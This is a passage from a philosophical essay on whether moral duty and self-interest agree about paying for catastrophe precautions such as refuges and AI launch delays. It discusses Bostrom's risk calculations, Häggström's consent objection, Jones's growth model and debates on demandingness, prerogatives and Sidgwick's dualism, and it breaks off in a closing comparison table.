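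Some invented numbers show how far apart those two costs can be. Suppose the country in the running example spends $5 per person each year on a refuge for 10,000 people, or $5 billion over ten years. Each occupant would otherwise have had a 1% chance of dying in the disaster, so the refuge saves 100 expected lives at $50 million each, five times what the citizens would pay for their own safety. Now suppose that one such disaster in a thousand would end humanity, and that the refuge would prevent extinction in one in ten of those cases. It then lowers the chance of extinction by two in a million, which saves 200 million expected lives at $25 each if 100 trillion future people are at stake. Even with 50 billion at stake, the cost is $50,000 per life.

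Whether self-interest supports the measure depends on whether it lowers the payers' own chance of dying. The refuge has places for only one citizen in 10,000 and does nothing for the rest. *Isolated refuges for surviving global catastrophes* even recommends keeping refuges secret to protect them after the catastrophe from outsiders, who would include nearly everyone whose taxes had built them.

The moral case depends on whether refuges would work. *Islands as refuges for surviving* reports that several earlier analyses concluded that most catastrophes are either too small or too large for refuges to help. The disaster in the running example leaves 50 million survivors in the country, who hardly need another 10,000 people to restart civilisation. Beckstead likewise expects refuges to add little to the world's stock of people, food and skills after a famine or a social collapse, and sees more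 promise in their isolation and coordination. Jebari is more hopeful and thinks that isolated, permanently occupied underground refuges could reduce the risk of extinction from many threats, including unknown ones. If a refuge would save humanity in only one case in a thousand rather than one in ten, the cost per life rises to $2,500 with 100 trillion future people at stake and to $5 million with 50 billion, though there could still be a duty to build it.

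Not every moral argument supports a refuge, however. *Islands as refuges* cites Jonas when it calls planning for survival a paramount duty, and a refuge suits his concern for the existence of humanity. But a refuge does nothing for a citizen who objects that a laboratory is endangering her without her consent. She could reasonably complain if the government built a refuge and left the laboratory open.

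Shulman and Thornley call refuges "pure longtermist goods", because they improve humanity's long-term prospects without doing much for the present generation. They suggest funding them by drawing on citizens' "altruistic willingness to pay", the amount people would give to uphold their moral commitments. If Americans would contribute an average of $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year, which Shulman and Thornley think is enough for extensive refuges. The US Department of Justice set a precedent when it counted what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to people who do. Shulman and Thornley also think arguments could raise the amount people would give. In one survey, the share of people who judged extinction uniquely bad compared with near-extinction rose from 23% to 50% when the researchers asked them to consider the long-term consequences.

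This is a sensible way to fund refuges, but it doesn't put them in every citizen's self-interest in the ordinary sense, because someone who doesn't care about future people still gets nothing for her $5. The conflict is minor when the cost is that low, but it would be serious under the policy that Shulman and Thornley warn against, in which a government treats the loss of future generations as overwhelmingly bad. Such a government might cut pensions and medical care to pay for self-sustaining colonies whose residents never leave.

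### Gambles that could benefit people now alive

A selfish citizen can even have a reason to oppose a precaution. Suppose the virus laboratory has a one in twenty chance of finding a drug that would add ten years to everyone's life. Each citizen can then expect to gain 0.5 years. If she has forty years left and a 1% chance of dying in a disaster that the laboratory causes, she can expect to lose 0.4 years. Her expected gain is larger than her expected loss, so she would vote against closing the laboratory even if closing it cost her nothing.

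The test is to imagine that the precaution is free. A selfish citizen wouldn't mind a free refuge or a free defence against a disaster in 150 years. Someone who would still refuse wants something that comes with the danger.

*Possible Divergence in AGI Risk Tolerance between Selfish and Altruistic agents* gives an example with much higher stakes. People can launch an extremely capable AI today, with a 50% risk of extinction, or wait 70 years and reduce the risk to 1%. If all goes well, the AI will cure ageing. A selfish person of 55 might choose to launch today, because she will almost certainly be dead in 70 years. Someone who cares about all future generations would find it abhorrent to accept a 50% risk that they never exist in order to launch 70 years sooner.

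Bostrom analyses this kind of choice in detail. He estimates that the average person now alive has about 40 years left. If a superintelligent AI kept everyone as healthy as a twenty-year-old, the yearly risk of death would stay at about 0.07%, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Let *x* be the probability that launching the AI kills everyone immediately. A launch raises life expectancy if

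(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true whenever *x* is below about 97%. If success would add only 20 years, people would be comparing 60 years with 40, and the limit would be 33%.

These limits depend on how people value the extra years. Under Bostrom's formulas, discounting later years at 3% a year cuts the 97% to about 44%, because most of the 1,400 years are far away. He also allows for extra years becoming less valuable as life gets longer, since few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining years and dying at once. This lowers the acceptable risk, though a launch can still be worthwhile at quite high risks if life afterwards would also be better.

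The limit also differs between people. If success adds 20 years for everyone, someone with five years left gains from a launch at any risk below 80%, but a child with eighty years left gains only if the risk is below 20%. Bostrom concludes that people who are old, sick or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable. The interests of people now alive therefore conflict, even leaving aside future generations.

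People could also wait while researchers make the AI safer. Bostrom calculates that if the risk of launching it is 50% today and falls by a tenth every year, people now alive would do best to wait 9.4 years. By then, on his assumptions, about a fifth of them will have died of other causes, and the risk will be about 19%. A longer wait would make the launch safer, but the additional deaths before it would outweigh that benefit.

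He puts off any analysis that also counts future generations, and he says the models don't by themselves support any particular policy, partly because a badly designed pause could push AI development into secret or military programmes, or become permanent. He has also rejected the idea that 97% is an acceptable level of risk. The calculation shows only when a launch would raise life expectancy, and it ignores, among other things, how gains and losses are distributed.

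### Adding later generations to the calculation

According to *The standard case for delaying AI appears to rest on non-utilitarian assumptions*, the usual moral case for delay treats the harm to people now alive as negligible compared with the loss of all future generations. Bostrom's model can be extended to show how much difference future generations make, although the extension is not his.

Suppose that, for every person now alive, later generations will live a total of *F* life-years, and that they will certainly exist unless the launch kills everyone. Without a launch, the total per living person is 40 + *F*. With a launch, the expected total is (1 − *x*) × (1,400 + *F*). The launch is better if *x* is below

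1,360 / (1,400 + *F*).

With eight billion people alive now and 80 years for each future person, the limits are:

| *F*, in life-years per living person | Number of future people | Highest risk worth taking |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 97% |
| 500 | 50 billion | 72% |
| 10,000 | 1 trillion | 12% |
| 1,000,000 | 100 trillion | 0.14% |

Caring about future people is therefore not enough to rule out the gamble. If humanity can expect only another 50 billion people, as it would with a one in five chance of extinction every century, the limit is still 72%. The limit falls below 1% only if the expected number of future people is very large.

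The limit also depends on the assumption that later generations are otherwise safe. Suppose other threats have a 10% chance of preventing them from existing, and a successful AI would remove those threats. With 100 trillion future people at stake, the limit rises from 0.14% to about 10%. Someone who cares mainly about the distant future should therefore accept roughly as much risk from the AI as it would remove. She might want to launch it when a comfortable young person would rather wait.

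The conflict is easier to see when people can choose the launch date. Take the case in which the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth every year, and suppose *F* is 10,000 and nothing else threatens later generations. The best wait is then about 35 years instead of 9.4, and the risk at launch is a little over 1%. Nearly 60% of the people alive today would die before the launch and miss the chance of a much longer life. After the first 9.4 years, every further year of waiting benefits later generations at the expense of people now alive.

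### Häggström on consent and preferences

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom says nothing about consent and largely ignores what people want. Häggström suspects that the average person would not accept a 95%, 20% or even 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in order to live to a thousand. Many people also care about future generations. Bostrom allows for love between relatives, but only among people now alive. He argues that concern for grandchildren favours waiting and concern for grandparents favours haste, so they may roughly cancel out.

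The objection about preferences is only partly an objection to Bostrom's account of self-interest. Someone who refuses a 1% risk for purely selfish reasons must think that 1,400 healthy years are worth no more than about 1.01 times the 40 she already expects. A few people may think so, but most of those who refuse probably doubt that the long life is really on offer, or care about what happens to everyone else. A refusal out of concern for everyone else is largely moral. It shows that a calculation of self-interest can't predict what people would choose, but it doesn't show that the calculation is wrong about their interests.

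His objection about consent is stronger. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who wants to jump a bridge that has begun to open, saving five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. The driver at least asks the passengers. Häggström admits that nobody could give each of eight billion people a veto, since that would in effect prohibit every project that affects many people. He wants democratic consent instead, through elections in which the risks of AI are a central issue and voters are well informed. In his reply to Bostrom, he suggests that a solid majority of the world's population should agree.

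This argument would apply even if future people didn't count. Häggström has come to regard appeals to future generations as an "impractical detour", because the AI might kill people who are alive now. The conflict is then between a duty to the living and their average self-interest. Launching the AI might raise average life expectancy and still wrong the young people who would have refused it. Majority rule could still let the old impose the gamble on the young, but it is better than letting a company decide for everyone.

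Bostrom notes in a footnote that the risk could also stand for the expected fraction of humanity that a launch would kill. One reader replied that the simple model would then favour killing nearly 97% of people for certain so that the rest could live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would call that monstrous. Yet anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should think the original gamble worse, because the survivors of the massacre could have descendants. Bostrom answered that killing people may differ morally from letting technology advance, even when the numbers are the same, and that the massacre would divide people into winners and losers. Both points are fair, but they appeal to morality, which the model leaves out, so the reader was right that we can't use the model to determine whether a launch is permissible.

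Even a low limit on risk can permit too much if people apply it repeatedly. Häggström discusses the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who said he would accept a 2% risk of extinction for the sake of continued AI development. If companies instead accepted a 2% risk with each new model, extinction would be more likely than not after 35 releases.

### Jones on economic growth and longer lives

Before he studied spending on safety, Jones asked how much risk of extinction the benefits of AI could justify in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), a working paper published as a journal article in 2024. He imagined a planner who adds up the welfare of everyone, now and in the future. In this scenario, AI would raise economic growth from 2% to 10% a year but carry a single initial risk of killing everybody.

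The risk the planner will accept depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, which economists measure with a number, γ. The planner accepts a risk of up to 4.9% when γ is 2 and up to 1.9% when γ is 3. Even infinite wealth would raise these limits only to 7.1% and 2.6%, because at these values of γ consumption can bring only a limited amount of satisfaction.

Longer lives make a much bigger difference. If the AI also cuts the yearly risk of death from 1% to 0.5%, life expectancy doubles from 100 years to 200. With growth at 10%, this raises the limits from 4.9% to 29% and from 1.9% to 26.5%. Someone who already has three televisions may not risk her life for a fourth, but she might risk it for another hundred years. Jones explains that lower mortality and extinction risk are "in the same units", since both concern people's chances of staying alive.

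Giving the future more weight makes the planner more cautious if AI brings only wealth. In the version with infinite wealth, less discounting lowers the limits to 3.1% and 0.9%. But if AI also halves mortality, less discounting raises both limits to about 91%, because later generations would live longer too. In a simpler example, where the same number of people are born each year and AI doubles their lifespans, a planner who doesn't discount at all would accept a risk of up to 50%. The extension of Bostrom's model gives nearly the same answer if a launch doubles *F* and *F* is very large.

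So people who care about the future should not always be more cautious than people who care only about themselves. But Jones compares launching AI now with never launching it. If a safer AI could bring the same long lives in thirty years, later generations would lose almost nothing by waiting, while many people now alive would lose their only chance at a long life. The conflict over when to launch would remain even if everyone agreed that AI should eventually arrive.

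Jones also warns that his planner treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Counting extinction as worse would lower the limits. In a simpler model by Jones, people choose how many years to run a dangerous AI, and the economy stops growing once they turn it off. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (Houlden, 2024) instead lets the economy keep growing at 2% a year, which reduces the best length of time from 37 years to 15 in one case. In another case, people should never turn the AI on.

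### What decides whether the two kinds of reason agree

Whether duty and self-interest agree about preventing a catastrophe depends on who pays, who benefits and when, not on the catastrophe's size. Both favour a precaution at a low enough price if the danger is close, the precaution protects the people who pay for it, and those people give up nothing they want more than safety. If any of these conditions fails, duty and self-interest can disagree at any price, and sometimes even when the precaution is free.

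Duty and self-interest can also agree about one response to a threat and disagree about another. Research that makes AI safer without delaying it helps both people now alive and later generations. In the example above, a pause of 9.4 years also helps both groups, but a pause of 35 years helps only later generations. Similarly, better seals on the laboratory could protect the citizens and still leave them the chance of a drug that lengthens their lives. Closing the laboratory would protect them more completely, but they would lose that chance.

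## Deciding which gives way when duty and self-interest conflict

Portmore imagines that his employer gives him a large pay rise. He has most moral reason to donate the extra money to effective charities and most self-interested reason to spend it on luxuries. People face a similar conflict, with much more at stake, when a precaution costs them more than its protection is worth to them. In the running example, the precaution would cost each citizen $500,000, or half her income for ten years, and the extra safety would be worth a tenth of that to her.

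Duty and self-interest might not conflict, since morality may already allow people to look after themselves. If it does, a citizen who refuses to pay does nothing wrong. She has to choose between her duty and her interests only if the duty requires her to pay even with that allowance.

### How much morality can demand

Suppose we always had to do whatever would produce the most good, counting everyone equally. A woman who spent the evening watching television would act wrongly if she could have volunteered at a food bank. She would also have to give away money until she was about as poor as the people it helped, and die if that would save two strangers. The complaint that no reasonable morality requires so much is called the demandingness objection, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Demands and Permissions/Prerogatives* sets out the main replies to it.

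One reply is that morality really is that demanding and we are worse than we like to think. The philosopher Peter Singer argues that if you must ruin your clothes to save a child drowning in a pond, you must also give a similar sum to save a child from famine. Critics answer that the drowning child is close by and that nobody else can help. A more serious limit, when the argument is applied to expensive precautions, is that the rescuer in Singer's example gives up very little. If you would lose both legs saving the child, it is much less obvious that you must do it. Giving up half your income for a decade is a sacrifice somewhere between these two.

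Another reply, from the philosopher David Sobel, is that people who make this objection count losses selectively. If the woman keeps her money and two people die, they lose far more than she would have lost by helping, yet nobody calls her permission to refuse "too demanding" on them. The usual answer is that only the person who has a duty can find it demanding. That explains how people use the word, but not why the victims' loss should count for less.

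Many philosophers nevertheless accept that we have prerogatives. Samuel Scheffler reasoned that each of us sees the world from a personal point of view and naturally cares more about our own projects, and that morality should reflect this. He suggested that a person might give her own good up to, say, ten times as much weight as anyone else's. Others argue that our time and money would not really be ours if we had to give them up whenever someone else would gain slightly more. A prerogative covers only losses to the person who acts, or perhaps to people close to her. You may save yourself instead of two strangers, but a bystander who can save either you or the strangers must save them.

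At $10 million a life, $500,000 is worth a twentieth of a life. On Scheffler's figure, a citizen may therefore keep her money unless it would save more than half an expected life. If only people now alive count, her share of the programme saves 0.005 expected lives, which is less than a twentieth, so she would have no duty to pay even without a prerogative. If one such disaster in a thousand would end humanity, and 100 trillion future people are at stake, her share saves about ten expected lives, and the prerogative no longer allows her to refuse.

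The weight of ten may be too low for such a large sacrifice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers think the weight should rise with the size of the sacrifice. You might have to accept a headache if others would gain five times what you lose, but not the loss of your legs unless they would gain twenty or thirty times as much. There may also be losses, such as being tortured to death, that nobody ever has to accept. Anyone who counts losing half her income among these would have to explain why, since many people live decently on half of what a citizen of a very rich country earns.

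The philosopher Liam Murphy limits the duty differently. He thinks you have to do only as much good as you would have to do if everybody else did their part. This limit would protect a citizen from having to pay the share of a neighbour who refuses, and it would let the second adult at Shue's pond leave one of the two children to drown. But it wouldn't reduce the $500,000, because that is already an equal share.

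### The stakes-sensitivity principle

Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, try to show that prerogatives rarely excuse us from protecting the far future. They first argue that, in the most important decisions people now face, the best options are those that are best for the far future. It doesn't follow that people must choose them, since an act can be best without being a duty. To close that gap, they propose that a person ought to choose an option close to the best one when three conditions hold:

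1. A great deal of value is at stake.
2. No serious prohibition, such as the one against torture, stands in the way.
3. The person's prerogatives are "comparatively minor".

They add that all three conditions hold in decisions such as which causes to support and which career to follow, at least for most people in rich countries. So in those decisions, people ought to choose an option close to the best for the far future.

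The principle is easy to accept in wartime, when people may have to give up luxuries, leave their families and risk their lives. It also explains what seems wrong with Immanuel Kant's view that you may not lie even to save a friend's life. Greaves and MacAskill accept that the principle may have exceptions however high the stakes, such as a parent's freedom to save her own child or an absolute ban on torture.

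The principle doesn't support a duty to avoid catastrophe at any cost, because its third condition limits it to minor sacrifices. Greaves and MacAskill are most confident about how people should direct money they already intend to give away. They find it less clear how much people should give in total, and allow that there may be a cap on the sacrifice anyone must make. They say only that rich societies are nowhere near such a cap today. That is convincing at $5,000 a head and fairly convincing at $50,000. At $500,000 a head, a country would give up half its output for ten years and be much closer to any plausible cap, so the principle doesn't require it to pay that much.

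The principle also requires choosing an option close to the best, and the programme may not be one. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that antimalarial bednets save a life for about $4,000, so a citizen with $500,000 to give could save about 125 lives that way. If one disaster in a thousand would end humanity, the programme would save ten, and the principle would give her no reason to choose it. The programme would save more lives than bednets only if more than about one such disaster in 80 would end humanity. So even someone who accepts very demanding duties may have no duty to pay for this precaution.

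### Mogensen on better acts and required acts

In *Staking Our Future*, Mogensen attacks an earlier and simpler version of the principle, which says that high stakes tend to make prerogatives and prohibitions insignificant. He borrows a case from T. M. Scanlon. Jones is stuck under electrical equipment at a television station and keeps getting painful shocks. Rescuers can free him now only by interrupting a World Cup match that has an hour left. Many people think they should free him now, however many viewers that would annoy.

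Someone might reply that freeing Jones also has the better outcome. Mogensen answers with a series of comparisons. It is better to spare a large group a pain slightly milder than Jones's than to spare Jones, and better still to spare an even larger group a pain slightly milder than that. As the series continues, the pain eventually becomes as mild as the viewers' annoyance. With enough viewers, letting the match go on would have the better outcome, yet the rescuers still ought to free Jones. The later conditions don't clearly exclude this case, since letting the match go on requires no personal sacrifice and the rescuers would be failing to help Jones rather than attacking him.

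Mogensen's main argument concerns people who don't exist yet. If Hiroko conceives now, an infection will cause her child to be born blind. If she waits a year, she will have a different child, who can see. Mogensen assumes, as most people do, that blindness lowers well-being, and agrees that it would be better to wait. But Hiroko could permissibly have the blind child if her only alternative were to have no child, and she could permissibly have no child if her only alternative were to have the sighted one. Mogensen finds no good explanation of why it would then be wrong to choose the blind child over the sighted one. If it isn't wrong once, it isn't wrong when she faces the same choice a million times, although the total loss could then be enormous. So the better act isn't necessarily required, even when the stakes are high.

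He explains this with the philosopher Joshua Gert's distinction between reasons that justify and reasons that require. You may break a promise to meet a friend for lunch in order to save a stranger at great risk to yourself. You may also stay at home playing video games instead of taking that risk. But you may not break the promise in order to play video games. The chance to save the stranger can justify breaking the promise, even though it doesn't require you to take the risk. Mogensen suggests that the happiness of possible future people gives us reasons that justify without requiring anything, whereas the prospect of a miserable life does require us not to create it.

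On this view, a country may pay $500,000 per person for the sake of future generations but doesn't have to. People now alive still have claims, but the protection is worth only $50,000 to each of them. Greaves and MacAskill reply that the argument proves too much. Most of the damage from climate change will fall on people not yet born, and any climate policy will affect who those people are. If we have no duty to act for the sake of their happiness, it is hard to explain why governments must cut emissions.

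Their reply is strong, and Hiroko's case isn't as secure as Mogensen needs. A natural explanation of her duty is that waiting gives her a child with all the benefits and without the harm. Mogensen answers that a doctor who can save only one of two patients needn't pass over the one who would have a painful recovery. But both patients already exist and have a claim to treatment, which gives the doctor a reason to treat them as equals. Hiroko's possible children have no such claim. It may be permissible to have no child but wrong to have a worse-off child when having a better-off one would take no extra sacrifice. That still wouldn't establish a duty to spend $500,000 to ensure that more people exist.

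### Heikkinen on adding up small benefits

Heikkinen's (2022) *Strong Longtermism and the Challenge from Anti-Aggregative Moral Views* develops the idea behind Jones's case. Many philosophers hold that no number of mild headaches could justify letting one person die. Some refuse to add up harms across people at all, and others do so only when the harms are similar enough in seriousness, so saving ten people from severe disability could outweigh saving one from death. Heikkinen argues that neither group can accept strong longtermism.

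In one of Heikkinen's cases, Lisa has $1 million to spend on medical care. She can save one person's life now, or set up a foundation that will treat at least a million people for minor ailments over the coming centuries. In another, Sarah can give $1 million to about a thousand very poor households, or to AI research with a very small chance of greatly improving an enormous number of future lives. Strong longtermism favours the foundation and the research because it adds up everyone's benefits. Someone who gives priority to the weightiest individual claim will save the one person and probably help the poor households.

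The second case depends on judging claims before we know who will benefit. The philosopher Johann Frick defends this approach with an example in which we must choose between two vaccines for a million children, all of whom would die without one. One vaccine leaves every child with a 1% risk of death. The other protects everyone except 10,000 children with a known gene, whom it will certainly kill. The expected number of deaths is 10,000 with either vaccine, but the first seems clearly better because no child faces more than a small risk.

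It would be absurd for one identifiable patient always to outweigh any number of statistical lives. Mogensen points out that we would then have to treat one dying patient rather than save billions by vaccinating a population. Heikkinen agrees and, following Frick, treats the weightiest claim as only part of what makes an act right. An enormous number of lives can therefore still outweigh that claim, which leaves longtermists some room to argue that the number at stake is large enough.

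Greaves and MacAskill object that a soldier, voter or protester is sometimes obliged to act, even though one person makes only a tiny difference to anyone else's prospects. Heikkinen answers that small benefits matter when nothing more serious competes with them, so you may have a duty to vote, but not if you have to leave someone to die on the way.

This reasoning often supports national self-interest when applied to the programme. At $500,000, each citizen would certainly lose half her income, and her risk of death would fall by half a percentage point. Each citizen's complaint against paying is about ten times as strong as her claim to protection, so no living citizen has a claim that outweighs the complaints. At $5,000, her claim to protection is stronger. The hardest question is whether possible future people have strong claims to exist. Heikkinen thinks coming into existence may benefit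 a person, but not as much as escaping extreme poverty does.

### Chappell's defence

The philosopher Charlotte Unruh gives a more general reason for rejecting the stakes-sensitivity principle. She thinks the duty to help others requires only that we help often enough, and that we may choose when and whom to help, even when we could do more good with little sacrifice. Richard Yetter Chappell replies that this is far too lax. Suppose a stranger is drowning and you could send a robot lifeguard by pressing a button. It would be indecent to refuse because you prefer to promote music. Now suppose a second button would support the arts, and you could press only one. Some people might think you may choose the arts over one life, but hardly anyone would think so if the first button would prevent a genocide.

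Chappell also thinks philosophers overestimate how much it matters whether we call the better act a duty. Good people want to act well, not just to avoid doing wrong, so they want to know which option they have most reason to choose. And a person can care about the best result because they care about each individual, and so want to help more of them, rather than because they care about an abstract total.

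His button examples persuasively show that the stakes can matter greatly when helping requires almost no sacrifice, which is all the principle needs for cheap precautions, but they don't show how much people must sacrifice when helping would cost half their income. His second point may be true of generous people, but it shifts from what we owe to what it would be admirable to do. In Portmore's Mother's Day example, this amounts to treating the flowers as more important than the card. A government that refused to pay would then be doing less well than it could, which is a milder criticism than saying that it had failed in its duty.

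### Whether moral reasons always win

Duty could still require more than self-interest allows. Suppose that one in ten such disasters would end humanity and that 100 trillion future people are at stake. If protection grows in proportion to spending, each citizen's $500,000 would save about 1,000 expected lives, far more than she could save with bednets. If no prerogative excuses her from paying, she is morally required to pay, even though she would be much better off if she didn't.

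The answer may seem obvious to someone who uses "moral" to mean whatever we have most reason to do. Hooker (1986), in *Why Should I Be Moral?*, calls this the broad sense and points out that it makes asking why we should be moral pointless. In the narrow sense, morality is one source of reasons among others and contrasts with prudence and etiquette. When the citizen wonders whether to do her duty, she means duty in this narrow sense.

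Those who think moral reasons always take priority over self-interest can appeal to blame. We blame people who do wrong without an excuse, but it seems unfair to blame someone for doing what she had most reason to do. If that is right, nobody ever has most reason to do wrong. But the argument supports two different conclusions. It may show that the citizen has most reason to pay, or that she never had a duty to pay because her reasons for keeping the money were too strong. To decide between these, we need to compare her reasons for paying with her reasons for keeping the money.

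Hooker thought it would be reassuring if moral reasons were always the strongest. He argued that moral requirements give us reasons to comply even if we have no desire to, and that these reasons sometimes outweigh self-interest. But he reluctantly concluded that they don't always.

People may also stop trying to be moral if it requires too much sacrifice. Fremstedal discusses the philosopher Robert Adams's claim that a serious and inescapable conflict between morality and happiness tends to weaken moral motivation. Even Kant, who put morality first, thought that someone with no hope of virtue and happiness ever coinciding would keep slipping into doubt. This doesn't prove that the citizen may refuse, since a duty can be discouraging and still be real, but it is a reason to organise society so that such conflicts seldom arise.

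### Sidgwick's dualism

Henry Sidgwick, a nineteenth-century English philosopher, thought neither duty nor self-interest overrides the other. In the closing chapter of his main work, *Methods of Ethics*, he reports that he finds it as certain as an axiom of arithmetic that he should do what promotes universal happiness. He also thought it reasonable for a person to put her own happiness first. His best argument for this, from earlier in the book, is that the difference between individuals is real and fundamental, so a person has a concern for how her own life goes that she doesn't have for anyone else's.

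Duty and self-interest would never conflict if God rewarded everyone who did their duty. Sidgwick wanted this to be true but had no intuition that it was, and he noted that in our experience most human desires go unfulfilled. Without such a guarantee, he concluded, practical reason is "divided against itself" whenever the two clearly conflict, and what we do depends on which of our non-rational impulses are stronger. He didn't recommend giving up morality. In ordinary cases duty agrees with self-interest, and people would still have sympathy and a good upbringing to guide them. He also left open whether we might believe that duty and happiness coincide in order to keep our thinking consistent, as scientists may rely on general assumptions they can't prove.

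The view seems to fit the experience of someone torn between her family's comfort and a distant catastrophe. Its main difficulty is that it doesn't distinguish large sacrifices from small ones. If reason can't settle any conflict between duty and self-interest, it can't settle whether the citizen should give up one dollar to save a million strangers, yet most of us are sure that she should.

Some philosophers doubt that the conflict has exactly two sides. Sidgwick examined three methods of ethics, including one based on common-sense moral rules, and Skorupski, in *Three Methods and a Dualism*, asks why there should then be only a dualism. Family loyalty is hard for Sidgwick to place, since a mother who saves her own child instead of two others is neither selfish nor impartial. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer try to eliminate the selfish side by arguing that evolution would have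 made us favour ourselves whether or not it was reasonable, so we shouldn't trust the intuition that it is. Crisp (2016), in *Rossian Pluralism, Egoism, and Pleasure*, replies that this kind of argument threatens impartial benevolence just as much. If he is right, the evolutionary argument gives us no reason to prefer either side.

### Parfit's rough comparisons

In *Conflicting Reasons*, Parfit (2016) agrees with Sidgwick that moral and self-interested reasons are both genuine, but thinks we can compare their strength, though only imprecisely. In his view, moral reasons often decisively outweigh self-interested ones. In many other cases, neither clearly outweighs the other, and we have sufficient reason to act on either.

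Suppose, with invented numbers, that a citizen's own loss counts for between five and fifty times as much as an equal loss to a stranger, and that no exact figure is correct. Her $500,000 is worth a twentieth of a life, so she should keep it if it would save less than a quarter of a life and pay if it would save more than two and a half lives. In between, she may rationally do either. She should pay if 1,000 lives are at stake, but not if only people now alive count, which leaves 0.005 lives at stake.

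This view fits most people's judgements better than Sidgwick's does, but it requires that the reasons themselves lack exact weights. If a citizen's loss counted for exactly ten times a stranger's, she would be free to choose only when the stranger's gain was exactly ten times her loss. She would have to keep the money if the gain was nine times her loss, and give it if the gain was eleven times. If the weights were exact but we couldn't measure them, she would be unsure what she must do, not free to choose. Scheffler's prerogative doesn't need the weights to be inexact, since it permits her to favour herself up to a limit and never forbids her to be generous.

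Parfit also accepts that we sometimes have sufficient self-interested reasons to act wrongly, but he believes that morality would be undermined if this happened often. It would happen very often if our duties to future people were very demanding, as some think they are. Parfit's position is therefore easiest to hold for those who think morality already includes generous prerogatives to favor our own interests.

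Parfit held that reasons come from facts about what is valuable, not from our desires. Smith, in *Desires, Values, Reasons, and the Dualism of Practical Reason*, objects that this supports a view like Sidgwick's. It might, because if some things are good impartially and others are good for a particular person, we have to explain how the two kinds of value can be compared, even roughly. Parfit can answer with clear cases, such as the one dollar and the million strangers, which suggest that they can be compared even if nobody can explain how.

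### No further "ought"

The pluralists mentioned at the start are untroubled by the lack of an overall verdict. Sidgwick thought that reason should be able to settle the conflict and is contradictory if it can't. Pluralists see no contradiction in saying that the citizen morally ought to pay and prudentially ought to refuse, just as a chess move can be good strategy and bad manners at a children's party.

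Copp (1997) argues in *The Ring of Gyges* that neither morality nor self-interest overrides the other. To rank them, we would need a further standard with more authority than both. If that standard has its authority because it ranks highest by its own criteria, then morality and self-interest could have authority in the same way. If it gets its authority from yet another standard, we have to ask the same question about that one.

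Evan Tiffany defends a similar view, which he calls deflationary, that we have reasons from many standpoints and none has an authority the others lack. Derek Baker argues that the only coherent account of an unqualified "ought" would commit us to preposterous conclusions about how to act.

Pluralists can explain why arguments between moralists and egoists seem never to end, but they also have to address extreme cases. The philosopher Ruth Chang has argued that we can plainly compare a very strong reason of one kind with a trivial reason of another. If the programme cost each citizen one dollar and all the benefits of her payment went to strangers, it would seem perverse to say only that she morally ought to pay and prudentially ought not to. A pluralist can reply that nearly everyone cares enough about strangers to pay the dollar, and that we mistake this agreement for a fact about what people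 ought to do overall. That is possible, but it is hard to believe that someone who refused would be making only a moral mistake.

### When morality loses

In *The Limits of Moral Authority* (2016), Dale Dorsey argues that we aren't always required to do what morality demands, and that doing so can even be a mistake. Unlike the pluralists, he thinks there is an overall answer to how we should act. Moral considerations contribute to that answer but don't always decide it.

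This view is attractive because it lets us keep life bearable without making morality less demanding. Someone who thinks impartial morality requires the citizen to give up half her income can say so, and add that she may have sufficient reason to refuse. Philosophers who rely on prerogatives have to fit her interests into morality itself, and opponents may suspect them of designing morality for the convenience of the rich.

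The view weakens moral criticism. If the citizen admits that she acted wrongly but shows that she had better reasons to do so, it is unclear what anyone could still ask of her. The view doesn't make refusal easy to justify, however, because self-interest can sometimes override moral duty without doing so when 1,000 lives are at stake. Dorsey, like Parfit, needs a way to weigh moral and personal reasons against each other, and with these numbers their views may well lead to the same conclusion.

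### Deriving morality from prudence

Duty and self-interest would not conflict if a prudent person already had enough reason to be moral. David Gauthier defended a version of the view that a prudent person does in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). People who can trust each other gain from agreements that selfish people would break. If others can usually tell whether we are trustworthy, each of us benefits from becoming someone who keeps fair agreements with similar people, even when cheating would gain us more on a particular occasion. Gauthier thought moral constraints are the terms such people would agree to.

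This works well for the programme at $5,000 a head, since everyone gains if everyone pays. At $500,000, every citizen loses a net $450,000 even if everyone keeps the agreement, so they have no reason to make it. Future people would gain enormously but can't offer anything in return. Gauthier noted that generations overlap, so each of us deals with people older and younger than ourselves, in a chain that stretches into the distant future. This gives us some reason not to ruin the world for our children, but bargaining between overlapping generations is unlikely to require the living to give up half their income.

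Arvan (2020), in *Neurofunctional Prudence and Morality*, starts from the fear of regret. In outline, his argument runs as follows:

1. When a decision has high stakes, a prudent person wants to avoid choosing something she will later regret.
2. She can't know what she will care about later. She may become more selfish, or she may come to care deeply about others.
3. The only way to be sure of satisfying her future self is to act on aims that every self she might become could accept.
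4. Since some of those possible selves care about other people and animals, such aims must be fair to those others as well as to her.

Arvan compares this to choosing from behind Rawls's veil of ignorance, without being able to bet on how likely each future is. One of the principles he derives makes it a guiding ideal to help all human and other sentient beings, "setting all costs aside". The principle describes only what to aim at, so it does not amount to a duty to avoid catastrophe at any cost. When people apply it, they have to consider the costs and negotiate fairly how much each of them should bear.

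Arvan acknowledges several objections, including doubts about why anyone should give equal consideration to future selves who are very unlikely to exist. An eighty-year-old who has never cared about distant generations has little reason to fear that she will start. She may also regret poverty more than having done nothing about a disaster that would happen after her death.

Hooker accepts that people who care only about themselves tend to have poorer lives, so it is usually in our interest to care about some other people. But caring about a few friends and relatives seems to be enough for that. And a person would probably be better off with moral motives that are strong but sometimes give way than with those of a completely moral person, which never do. These derivations therefore support ordinary decency much better than they support enormous sacrifices for strangers.

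### The $500,000 for a citizen and for a government

The table assumes, as before, that $500,000 saves about 1,000 lives in expectation. The last seven rows also assume that morality requires the citizen to pay.

| Position | A citizen spending her own money | A government spending everyone's |
|---|---|---|
| A prerogative to count her own good tenfold | Must pay, unless the multiplier rises steeply with the sacrifice | Has no such prerogative, but must consider its citizens' |
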